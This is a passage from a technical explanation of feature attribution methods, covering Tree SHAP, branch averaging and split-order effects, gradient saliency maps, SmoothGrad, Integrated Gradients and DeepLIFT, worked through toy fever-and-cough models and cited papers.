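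Tree SHAP sends both the patient and the background patient down the tree. A mixed record takes some features from one and the rest from the other. At a node where both patients go the same way, the mixed record does too. Where they go different ways, it follows the patient who supplied the tested feature. To reach a given leaf, the record must therefore take a certain set $A$ of features from the patient and another set $B$ from the background patient. The remaining features don't affect whether it reaches that leaf. If a feature would have to come from both patients, no mixed record can reach the leaf.

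As the patient's features arrive one by one, the leaf's output $u$ switches on when the last feature of $A$ arrives, provided that no feature of $B$ came earlier. It switches off when the first feature of $B$ arrives. Counting the orders in which this happens, with $a$ and $b$ for the sizes of the two sets, gives each feature in $A$ a contribution of

$$u\,\frac{(a-1)!\;b!}{(a+b)!}$$

and each feature in $B$ a contribution of

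$$-u\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}.$$

The calculation no longer requires a sum over subsets. The algorithm only has to track $A$ and $B$ as it moves down the tree, and it can skip every branch that neither patient's values would follow.

The correlated population from the previous section is a good test. The prediction to explain is for a patient with both symptoms, and the model is the original fever-and-cough tree, whose only nonzero leaf has a value of 80.

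| Background patient | Share of patients | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Neither symptom | 40% | 40 | 40 |
| Fever only | 10% | 0 | 80 |
| Cough only | 10% | 80 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 24 | 24 |

For each row, Tree SHAP compares two people's scores, for example to explain why this patient scores higher than one who has a fever but no cough. The final SHAP values are averages over these comparisons.

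The algorithm makes a separate pass for every background patient, so its running time is $O(TL|B_0|)$ for a background sample of size $|B_0|$. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, note that the SHAP documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 rows, and that the variance of the sampling error is inversely proportional to the number of rows. In the example, the values for fever in the table have a standard deviation of about 27. With 100 random background patients, the estimate of 24 would have a standard error of about 2.7, and with 1,000 it would be about 0.8. The algorithm computes exact values for the background sample, so this error comes from using a sample in place of the population.

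### Trees that agree on every patient but not on the explanation

Branch averaging needs no background sample, because the tree already stores how many training rows passed through each node. On the correlated population, though, the contributions oddly depend on which feature the tree tests first. If it tests fever first, $v$ is 32 with nothing known, 64 with only fever known, 40 with only cough known and 80 with both known. Fever adds 32 or 40, depending on the order in which the features become known, and cough adds 8 or 16. If the tree tests cough first, the two features' contributions swap.

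| Method | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Branch averaging, fever tested first | 36 | 12 |
| Branch averaging, cough tested first | 12 | 36 |
| Replacement from background data | 24 | 24 |
| Conditioning | 24 | 24 |

Both trees compute the same function, in which fever and cough are interchangeable, and the two symptoms are equally common. Yet one symptom gets three times as much credit as the other. In this population, splitting first on either symptom reduces the training error equally, so which one gets more credit depends on how the software breaks the tie.

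This also limits what consistency guarantees. Suppose the old model tests cough first, as in the second row. The new model tests fever first and adds 10 points for every patient with a cough, as Model B does. The new model relies more on cough, and replacement raises cough's value from 24 to 29, but branch averaging lowers it from 36 to 15.5. The consistency theorem still holds, but it concerns changes in $v$, and under branch averaging $v$ can change in ways that the predictions do not. The example is contrived, because training would normally put cough first in the new model. Still, cough's value falls even though its effect has grown, which is the same fault Lundberg and colleagues found in the Saabas method.

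Filom and colleagues give a less symmetrical example, in which two trees compute the same function of two features and score almost the same on the usual measures of split quality. For a region of inputs, branch averaging ranks the first feature above the second in one tree and below it in the other. They also show that the values from branch averaging need not approach those from either replacement or conditioning, however large the training set. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another pair of trees with identical predictions, where a feature's contribution is positive in one tree and negative in the other.

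Under implementation invariance, two models that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions. Filom and colleagues, who worked at the lender Discover Financial Services, mention that this matters in practice because US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. With branch averaging, the top factor on that list could depend on how the splits inside the model are arranged, even though the arrangement has no effect on who gets a loan.

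Someone who uses branch averaging has several replies:

- If the features are independent in the training data, the problem disappears, because branch averaging then equals replacement. This is true but covers few real datasets.
- A boosted model has many trees, and their orders may partly cancel. A model that averages one fever-first tree and one cough-first tree would get 24 for each symptom. But Frye and colleagues still saw the effect of split order in a random forest.
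- Replacement has its own problem with impossible inputs. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, choose branch averaging for this reason, and because critics have shown that explanations based on such inputs can be open to manipulation. They regard branch averaging as a convenient approximation to conditioning.

The last reply is the most serious, but the approximation can be poor. When only cough is known, branch averaging on the fever-first tree gives the same value as replacement, so people who object to replacement can't rely on the method to avoid it. Branch averaging is easier to defend as a quick default for models with weakly related features than as an estimate of a definite quantity.

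The calculation can stay fast without depending on split order if the trees are symmetric, as CatBoost's are. In a symmetric tree, all nodes at the same level test the same feature against the same threshold. Each leaf therefore corresponds to one combination of answers, and the training counts in the leaves show how common each combination is. In the example, the four leaves would hold 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of the patients, and these shares are enough to calculate replacement exactly.

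Filom and colleagues use this to derive a formula for the SHAP values under replacement, with the whole training set as background data. Their program calculates a table of values for every leaf once and then looks them up. For a model with 1,000 trees, trained on 10 million rows of particle-physics data, they report that preparing the tables took 51 seconds without parallel processing and explaining 100 predictions took 0.07 seconds.

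The method is also feasible because most trees use only some of the features, and under replacement a tree adds nothing to the SHAP value of a feature it never tests. On a superconductor dataset with 81 features, the average CatBoost tree tested 7.5 features and the average XGBoost tree tested 25. The formula doesn't carry over directly to XGBoost or LightGBM because their trees may not be symmetric and the counts in their leaves don't always determine how common each combination is.

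### Faster algorithms and rounding errors

Later work has made branch averaging faster still. According to Li and colleagues, the fastest earlier algorithm was Linear TreeShap, from 2022, which takes $O(LD)$ time for one tree, compared with $O(LD^2)$ for the original. It represents the totals for the different set sizes as the coefficients of a polynomial, so adding a feature to the path is a multiplication. The algorithm can then sum the polynomials of all the leaves below a branch before it extracts a feature's contribution, whereas the original repeats the extraction at every leaf.

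Linear TreeShap stores each polynomial as a list of its values at fixed points so that it can multiply polynomials quickly. Recovering the coefficients requires inverting a matrix, which can greatly magnify small rounding errors. Li and colleagues measure this with the matrix's condition number, which bounds the magnification. The condition number grows exponentially with tree depth and already exceeds 100,000 at depth 20.

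Their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap, also runs in $O(LD)$ time but avoids the inversion by writing the Shapley value as a weighted sum of gradients of a smoothed version of $v$. They report that Linear TreeShap's error can be up to $10^{15}$ times as large as TreeGrad-Shap's. They measured this on single decision trees, trained to different depths on a click-prediction dataset with only 11 features, few enough to compute the exact values by summing directly over all subsets. The error is the distance between an algorithm's values and the exact ones, averaged over five inputs. TreeGrad-Shap was also more accurate than the original Tree SHAP in the SHAP package.

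A ratio of $10^{15}$ may overstate the problem in practice, because it is the largest ratio they found and because an accurate algorithm has an error close to zero. The absolute errors matter more. Li and colleagues also built TreeProb, a variant with a better-behaved matrix, and tested it with the number of points equal to the depth of the tree. Its error was about $10^{-8}$ with 35 points, which is negligible, but reached 10 with 65 points, which makes the values useless.

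Boosted trees are usually much shallower. In the models that Filom and colleagues trained on four datasets, the average depth was at most 6 for XGBoost, 8 for CatBoost and about 13 for LightGBM. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, and a condition number of 100,000 would make roughly five of them inaccurate. For typical boosted models, the choice of $v$ therefore matters far more than rounding. TreeGrad-Shap uses branch averaging, so it would still return 36 and 12 for the fever-first tree.

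## What a gradient says about a feature, and what it leaves out

Tree SHAP works by going through the leaves of decision trees, so it cannot be applied to a neural network. Early methods for explaining networks used the size of the gradient as a measure of a feature's importance.

### From one backward pass to a saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced saliency maps for networks that classify photographs. They started from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters for a class. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ it behaves roughly like a linear model:

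$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x_0) + \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x_{0,i}), \qquad w_i = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x_0}.$$

Here $S_c$ is the network's raw score for class $c$, before the final softmax step turns all the class scores into probabilities. Simonyan and colleagues preferred raw scores because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

The calculation has three steps:

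1. Run the network on the image and store the value of every unit.
2. Work backwards from the class score to the pixels. Each connection multiplies the signal by its weight, and each ReLU multiplies it by 1 if the unit was active and by 0 if it was not. Add up the signals that reach the same pixel by different routes.
3. Drop the signs. For a colour image, keep the largest of each pixel's three values.

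In the one-unit network from the fever example, the sum inside the ReLU for a patient with both symptoms is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so the unit is active. The signal for each symptom is the output weight times 1 for the active ReLU times the input weight, or $80 \times 1 \times 1 = 80$.

Dropping a gradient's sign hides whether a brighter pixel would raise or lower the score. But Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that dropping it gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs. They suggest this is because the sign depends on context in such images, where gradients are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. The sign is more informative for white digits on black.

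Saliency maps contain information about where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues used them to start a colour-based segmentation and drew a box around the result. This method had an error rate of 46.4% in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but the winner had trained on object locations, while Simonyan and colleagues had used only image labels. The result is impressive for such a simple method, although finding an object is easier than measuring how much each pixel contributed to a score.

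The values in a saliency map are rates, in points of score per unit of brightness. All pixels share one brightness scale, so their rates can be meaningfully compared, but the columns of a table usually have different units. Suppose a credit score rises by 0.001 points per euro of income and 0.5 points per year of age. Age has the larger gradient. If the model measures income in thousands of euros instead, income's gradient becomes 1 and the ranking reverses, although no prediction has changed.

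### Multiplying the gradient by the input

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) improved on saliency maps by multiplying the gradient for each input by that input's value. The product estimates how much the output would fall if the input were zero, assuming the slope is constant between the input's value and zero.

Like the contributions in the house-price model, the product of gradient and input depends on where the input's scale has its zero, but not on its unit. If a network's score rises by 2 points per degree Celsius of body temperature, a patient at 39 °C gets a product of 78. In kelvins, with the network's constant adjusted to keep every prediction the same, the gradient is still 2 but the product is about 624.

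In images, black pixels often have the value zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that gradient times input can then never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognises the ball. They also warn that the product can look sharper than a saliency map just because the photograph has sharp edges.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Saliency maps often look noisy, with bright pixels scattered across the background. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates with very small changes in the input. To check, they changed an image too slightly for a person to notice and tracked the gradient with respect to one pixel. The gradient varied widely, although the network classified the image correctly throughout.

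Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of $n$ copies of the image with random noise added:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

*SmoothGrad* recommends a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. In a random sample of 200 images, its maps looked more coherent than plain gradient maps. But there was no correct answer to compare the maps with, and the paper acknowledges that the scattered pixels may matter to the network. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that some noisy copies contain values outside the valid pixel range, which introduces more noise. A pure white pixel falls outside the range in half of the copies.

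SmoothGrad still measures a slope, but over a small neighbourhood instead of at a single point. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows the consequence in a regression example where three features had linear effects. Both the plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave each of these features a value close to 1 for every input, whether the feature had moved that prediction a lot or hardly at all.

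Another group of methods changes the backward pass. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets the signal at a ReLU to zero if the unit was inactive or if the signal is negative. This tends to produce sharp pictures, but the result is no longer a gradient. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the method cannot identify features that lower the output.

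### Saturation

Tseng's *Interpretable Neural Networks* gives the example of a network with a single ReLU. When the input moves from a reference value of 2 to an actual value of −2, the output goes from 2 to 0, a change of −2, and the only feature must be responsible for all of it. Yet the gradient at −2 is 0. The gradient at the reference input is also misleading, because a slope of 1 over a distance of −4 would give a change of −4. The output falls during the first half of the move and stays flat during the second, so the average slope is 1/2, which gives the correct −2. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both build on average slopes of this kind.

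*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) turns the example into a requirement. If an input differs from the reference input in only one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Both the plain gradient and gradient times input fail this requirement wherever the output has flattened.

A large network's output can also be nearly flat around an input, so that its gradients there are small. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes an image classifier that gave the label "fireboat" a probability of 0.999961, while gradient times input, summed over all the pixels, was 0.000046.

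Most of this gap comes from the final conversion to probabilities. A probability $p$ changes by $p(1-p)$ per unit of log odds, which is only about 0.000039 here. Dividing gradient times input by this factor gives about 1.2 units of log odds, while the prediction's log odds are about 10. Explaining the log odds instead of the probability would therefore help a great deal, but much of the prediction would still be missing.

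*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) dimmed photographs and tracked a network's output as they grew brighter. For most images, the output had already flattened at 20% of full brightness, and the raw scores flattened too. The paper hypothesizes that gradients for important features shrink once the network has learned those features well, because the inputs then lie far from the boundary between classes. If so, a small gradient can indicate that a feature matters.

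### Redundancy and overcounting

Saturation can also hide two features behind each other. Suppose that either symptom is now enough for the full score:

$$g(\text{fever}, \text{cough}) = 80\,\bigl[1 - \max(0,\ 1 - \text{fever} - \text{cough})\bigr].$$

A patient with neither symptom scores 0, and everyone else scores 80. For a patient with both, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the unit is inactive and both gradients are 0. Leave-one-out, or occlusion, removes each symptom in turn and runs the network again. Either symptom alone still produces a score of 80, so this method also gives 0 to both, although together they account for the whole score. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network of this form to show that both kinds of method have this weakness.

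Shapley values avoid this problem by also considering each symptom's effect when the other is absent. With a symptom-free patient as the reference input, whichever symptom is added first raises the output by 80 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each symptom 40.

The original network, which requires both symptoms, has the opposite problem. Gradient times input gives 80 to fever and 80 to cough, or 160 in total, for a score of 80. Near this patient the network is equal to

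$$80 \cdot \text{fever} + 80 \cdot \text{cough} - 80,$$

and gradient times input credits the symptoms with the first two terms but leaves out the constant. Leave-one-out counts the score twice as well, because removing either symptom brings it down to 0.

| Patient with both symptoms | Gradient times input | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms needed | 80 and 80 | 80 and 80 | 40 and 40 |
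| Either symptom enough | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 40 and 40 |

The omitted constant also makes the attributions jump. Suppose the network that needs both symptoms receives their severity on a scale from 0 to 1, and a patient has a fever of 0.9. With a cough of 0.09, the unit is inactive and fever's attribution is 0. Raising the cough to 0.11 increases the score by less than one point, to 0.8, but increases fever's attribution to 72.

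The error in gradient times input depends on how much the slope changes. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for smooth models, any attribution that satisfies completeness, linearity and a sensitivity condition equals gradient times input plus a remainder. The remainder is zero for linear models, but for others it is quadratic in the input, so it can be large when the input is far from zero.

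### Why the gradient of a tree is zero

The gradient is the limit of

$$\frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

as $h$ goes to zero, where $e_i$ changes only feature $i$. Suppose a tree tests whether a patient's temperature is above 38 °C. At 39 °C, any change of less than one degree leaves the patient in the same leaf, so the numerator is exactly 0 and the gradient is 0. At the threshold itself, a tiny step in one direction changes the output by a fixed amount. Dividing that amount by an ever smaller $h$ gives ever larger numbers, so there is no gradient.

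A sum of trees has more steps than a single tree, but it is still flat between them. A boosted model could closely follow the earlier house-price formula by rising 3,000 euros at each additional square metre. Its slope would be 0 almost everywhere, while the linear model's slope is 3,000 euros per square metre everywhere, yet both would predict a price about 30,000 euros higher for a house of 100 square metres than for one of 90. The chance that a continuous feature lies exactly on a threshold is zero, an assumption that *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* states explicitly. A saliency map of a boosted model would therefore be blank for practically every input.

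SmoothGrad doesn't help, because it averages gradients that are almost all zero. Adding up gradients along a path doesn't help either, because it misses the jumps where all the change takes place. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) extended Integrated Gradients for this reason in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*. They worked on loan underwriting at ZestFinance, where a single model may combine boosted trees with a neural network. The gradient of such a model is misleading in a less obvious way. If a model averages the fever-and-cough tree and the one-unit network, its gradient for a patient with both symptoms is a plausible-looking 40 for each symptom, all of which comes from the network.

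One can still measure a tree model's sensitivity by changing an input by a fixed amount, such as one degree or ten square metres, and running the model again, but the result depends on the size of the change.

The TreeGrad-Shap algorithm of Li and colleagues does use gradients for decision trees. It treats each feature as known with some probability and differentiates the expected value of $v$ with respect to those probabilities, rather than the feature values. For the fever-and-cough tree with equally common combinations, the derivative for fever is 20 when cough is unknown and 40 when cough is known. These are the amounts that fever adds when it arrives before cough and after cough, and they don't describe the effect of a slightly higher temperature.

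### Questions of sensitivity and questions of contribution

Many of these failures come from using a gradient to measure a feature's contribution. A gradient is a very good measure of sensitivity because, wherever it exists, it gives the correct rate of change in the output for small changes in the input. It also needs no reference input, so the analyst doesn't have to justify choosing one.

Gradients also take little compute. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. One backward pass computes the gradient for all of them, while leave-one-out needs a separate run of the network for each. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that methods that remove or alter inputs can take hours for a single image.

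Ancona and colleagues separate the two purposes with a linear model of an investor's capital in ten years,

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts in two investments. Someone with more money to invest should look at the gradient, which favours the second investment by almost ten to one. Now suppose the investor has put 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. The first will then account for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for only 10,000. Both answers are correct, but they rank the investments in opposite orders.

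In a nonlinear model, a feature's gradient and its contribution can have different signs. For example, a drug's predicted benefit might rise by 1 point per milligram up to a dose of 10 and fall by 1 point per milligram after that. If doses in the population are spread evenly between 0 and 20, the average prediction is 5. Doses of 8 and 12 both have a predicted benefit of 8, so their SHAP values are both +3, but the gradient is +1 at the first dose and −1 at the second. The SHAP value shows that each dose gives a better result than average, but not whether to raise or lower the dose.

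Other complete methods share this weakness with SHAP. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at the prediction minus the reference prediction, whatever the slope. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For moderately rich model classes, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input. The plain gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem does not cover it.

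The two networks in the fever example show the same limitation for larger changes. Each symptom gets a Shapley value of 40 in both networks, but curing the patient's cough would lower the score to 0 in the network that needs both symptoms and leave it at 80 in the other. With the four equally common groups of patients as background data, each symptom gets 30 in the first network and 10 in the second. These values distinguish the networks, but neither is the effect of curing the cough. Leave-one-out gives that effect exactly, 80 in the first network and 0 in the second, although it can't divide the score between the symptoms.

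The choice of method should therefore follow from the question:

| Question | What to compute |
|---|---|
| How much could a small measurement error change the score? | The gradient |
| Which tiny changes to an image would most affect its classification? | The gradient |
| What would this applicant's score be with 5,000 euros less debt? | The model's output for the changed input |
| Why is this applicant's score above average? | A SHAP value or another complete attribution |

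A gradient gives only a first estimate for the third question, because the slope may change before the debt has fallen by 5,000 euros. Bilodeau and colleagues find that, once the task is clearly defined, running the model repeatedly can work better than more complex attribution methods.

Gradients are also a poor fit for yes-or-no features. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Propagation-based explanations*, point out that a small change to a discrete feature has no meaning. In the network that requires both symptoms, a patient with only a fever is exactly at the corner of the ReLU, where the slope is 0 on one side and 80 on the other. Adding a cough would raise the score from 0 to 80, but software typically reports a gradient of 0, which suggests that a cough would make no difference.

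## Measuring a network's features against a reference input

A gradient describes how a network behaves near one input, but a contribution requires a second input for comparison. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both start from a reference input $r$ that the user chooses, such as a patient without symptoms or a black image. They then divide the finite change

$$f(x) - f(r)$$

among the features, so a feature's impact is its share of this change. The network never has to run with a blank, because both $x$ and $r$ are complete inputs. For the patient with fever and cough, the amount to divide is $80 - 0 = 80$. A feature with the same value in both inputs gets nothing. The two methods differ in how they calculate the other shares, and this matters when features interact.

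### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method moves from the reference input to the actual input in a straight line, changing all the features together. It averages each feature's gradient along the line and multiplies the average by the feature's total change:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(r + \alpha(x-r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

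Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from $r$ to $x$. In the single-ReLU example, where the input moves from 2 to −2, the average slope is 1/2 and the attribution is $-4 \times \tfrac12 = -2$.

For the network $80\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, points on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ represent patients with equally severe fever and cough. The ReLU is inactive on the first half of the line and active on the second, so each feature's gradient is 0 and then 80, with an average of 40. Both features change by 1, so fever and cough each get 40. In the network where either symptom is enough, the gradients are 80 on the first half and 0 on the second, so each symptom gets 40 there too. The plain gradient gave both symptoms 0 in that network because it is evaluated only at the end of the line.

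The same thing happens on a larger scale with the fireboat photograph. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog shows the gradients for copies of the picture at different levels of brightness. The gradients are largest on the boat and its spout of water in the darkest copies. As the picture gets brighter, the area around the boat becomes relatively more important, but by then the gradients are so small that they add little to the total.

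### Why the attributions add up

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let $g(\alpha) = f(r + \alpha(x-r))$ be the network's output along the line. Its rate of change is

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - r_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(r + \alpha(x-r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(r)$, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) describes this as the fundamental theorem of calculus for line integrals, with the integral split into one part per pixel.

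The proof requires the output to change continuously along the line. This is true of ReLU networks, even though their slope can change abruptly, but not of trees, because their output jumps.

### Numerical error

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - r_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\bigl(r + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}.$$

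Each point requires a backward pass. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, but its highly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000. The paper recommends comparing the sum of the attributions with $f(x) - f(r)$ and adding steps if the two don't match.

With $m = 5$ steps, three of the five points on the fever-and-cough line fall where the ReLU is active. Each symptom then gets $80 \times \tfrac35 = 48$, and the sum is 96 instead of 80. With 51 steps, the sum is 81.6. Any even number of steps gives exactly 80 here, because the ReLU's corner is at the midpoint of the line.

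The check can also miss errors that cancel. Consider

$$80\max(0,\ x_1 - \tfrac12) + 80\min(x_2,\ \tfrac12),$$

again from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The correct attributions are 40 and 40. Five steps give 48 and 32, which add up to exactly 80. Doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the individual attributions move is a better test, though it costs more.

### What the axioms establish

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued that experiments can't easily separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model, so they judged methods by axioms. Besides completeness, they ask for:

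- **Sensitivity.** Completeness already implies the condition that the plain gradient failed, which concerns inputs that differ from the reference in one feature. In addition, a feature that the function doesn't depend on gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** Networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- **Linearity.** The attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
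- **Symmetry preservation.** If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they get equal attributions.

All of these except the last hold for any method that adds up gradients along a fixed path from $r$ to $x$, but the choice of path affects how the score is split between features. If the path raises fever to its full value before cough, the score rises only during the second stage, so fever gets 0 and cough gets 80. The opposite order gives fever 80 and cough 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that the straight line is the only single path that always treats symmetric features alike.

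This result is weaker than it may sound, because averaging the two bent paths also gives 40 and 40, and the paper acknowledges that such averages, which include Shapley values, satisfy all of its axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four other sets of axioms that single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. But as Sarpong and Commey observe, every such theorem fixes the class of methods in advance. The axioms also don't determine the reference input.

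The straight line can also pass through inputs unlike the training data. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan worry that Shapley values depend on unrealistic mixtures of the input and the reference, but their own method evaluates the network on nearly black photographs. In the fireboat example, most of the rise in the output occurs below 20% brightness, so most of the attribution comes from how the network treats very dark pictures. A dimmed photograph is still a more natural input than one with half its pixels blacked out. In tabular data, the line can pass through less plausible records, such as a person who is 40% of the way from one occupation to another.

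Integrated Gradients can help find faults in a network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a biological target. Several atoms got identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. This revealed that the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so it couldn't tell those atoms apart. In a network that classifies questions, the method showed that the name "charles" counted as evidence that a question was yes-or-no.

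### DeepLIFT replaces gradients with slopes

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids the integral by comparing only the two ends of the line. It makes the comparison at every unit of the network as well as at the output. Write $\Delta t$ for the difference between a unit's value on the actual input and its value on the reference input. If $C(x \to t)$ is the part of $\Delta t$ that DeepLIFT assigns to an earlier unit $x$, the multiplier is

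$$m(x \to t) = \frac{C(x \to t)}{\Delta x}.$$

A multiplier is a slope over a finite distance, whereas a gradient is a slope at a point. The basic version of the method has four steps:

1. Run the network on the reference input and on the actual input, and store the value of every unit both times.
2. For a weighted sum, use the weights as multipliers. This is the Linear rule.
3. For a nonlinear function with a single input, such as a ReLU, use $\Delta y / \Delta x$. This is the Rescale rule. If $\Delta x$ is close to zero, use the gradient to avoid dividing by a tiny number.
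4. Work backwards from the output to get a multiplier for each feature, and multiply it by $x_i - r_i$.

The last step relies on a chain rule for multipliers. If $x_i$ affects the output $z$ through the units $y_j$, then

$$m(x_i \to z) = \sum_j m(x_i \to y_j)\; m(y_j \to z).$$

This rule has the same form as the chain rule for gradients, so one backward pass is enough to compute the attributions. The contributions at each layer add up to that layer's effect on the output, so the final attributions are complete.

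In the single-ReLU example, the input changes by −4 and the output by −2, so the multiplier is 1/2 and the attribution is −2, as before. In the network that needs both symptoms, the sum inside the ReLU goes from −1 to 1 and the ReLU's output goes from 0 to 1. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore 1/2, so each symptom has a multiplier of $80 \times \tfrac12 \times 1 = 40$ and an attribution of 40.

DeepLIFT's slope also removes the jump that affected gradient times input. With a fever of 0.9 and a cough of 0.11, the score is 0.8, but gradient times input attributed 72 to fever. The ReLU's input has risen by 1.01 from the reference and its output by 0.01, so DeepLIFT attributes about 0.71 to fever and about 0.09 to cough.

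The two methods agree in these examples because the input to a first-layer ReLU changes at a constant rate when the features move along a straight line, so the ReLU's average slope equals $\Delta y / \Delta x$. Rescale and Integrated Gradients therefore give identical results for any network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a linear output. With more layers, the inputs to later units no longer change at a constant rate, and the results can differ.

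DeepLIFT also requires choosing which output to explain. Suppose a network applies a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, to the sum $x_1 + x_2$. The reference input $(0,0)$ gives an output of 0.5. For the input $(50, 0)$, the output is almost 1 and $x_1$ gets a contribution of 0.5. For $(100, 100)$, the output is still almost 1, but $x_1$ gets only 0.25, although its contribution to the sum has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the value before the sigmoid. For a network with several classes, they also subtract each feature's average contribution across all the classes, because raising every class score by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities.

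### The RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule can hide a feature whose effect cancels inside a unit. Suppose a workshop has $x_1$ bicycle frames and $x_2$ pairs of wheels, and a network calculates the number of bicycles it can build as

$$\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2).$$

If the reference is an empty workshop and the input is three frames and one pair of wheels, the output is one bicycle. The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so Rescale gives it a multiplier of 1. The frames contribute 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, and the wheels contribute 1. Integrated Gradients also attributes the whole output to the wheels, because they are the scarcer part all along the line between the reference and the input.

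Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because a bicycle needs both parts. Their RevealCancel rule separates the positive changes entering a unit, $\Delta x^+$, from the negative ones, $\Delta x^-$. For a unit $y = f(x)$ with reference value $x^0$, it assigns the positive changes

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\bigl[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\bigr].$$

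The formula for $\Delta y^-$ is the one for $\Delta y^+$ with the signs swapped. $\Delta y^+$ and $\Delta y^-$ are the Shapley values for a game with two players, the positive group and the negative group. Each group then has its own multiplier, $\Delta y^+/\Delta x^+$ or $\Delta y^-/\Delta x^-$.

In the workshop, the frames raise the ReLU's input by 3 and the wheels lower it by 1. Adding the frames raises the ReLU's output by 3 if the wheels are absent and by 2 if they are present, so $\Delta y^+$ is the average, 2.5. Adding the wheels changes the output by 0 if the frames are absent and by −1 if they are present, so $\Delta y^-$ is the average, −0.5. The frames get $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$ and the wheels get 0.5.

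Whether this is an improvement depends on the question. For example, a manager deciding what to buy needs to know that wheels are the bottleneck. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the choice between the two answers for this function somewhat subjective.

Sharing the credit is more clearly desirable when the aim is to find every pattern that a network uses. Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on simulated 200-letter DNA sequences, into which they had inserted short patterns that two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind to. One of the network's tasks was to detect sequences with both kinds of pattern. For this task, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern zero or negative credit even though both patterns were present, a mistake that RevealCancel did not make.

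However, RevealCancel can amplify noise. Suppose a ReLU's input is −1 for the reference, and changes of +3 and −3 leave it at −1, so the unit is inactive both times. RevealCancel still assigns +1 to the positive change and −1 to the negative one, because the positive change alone would have activated the unit. In the DNA network, the cleanest results came from Rescale in the early layers, where such changes were probably noise, and RevealCancel in the later fully connected layer.

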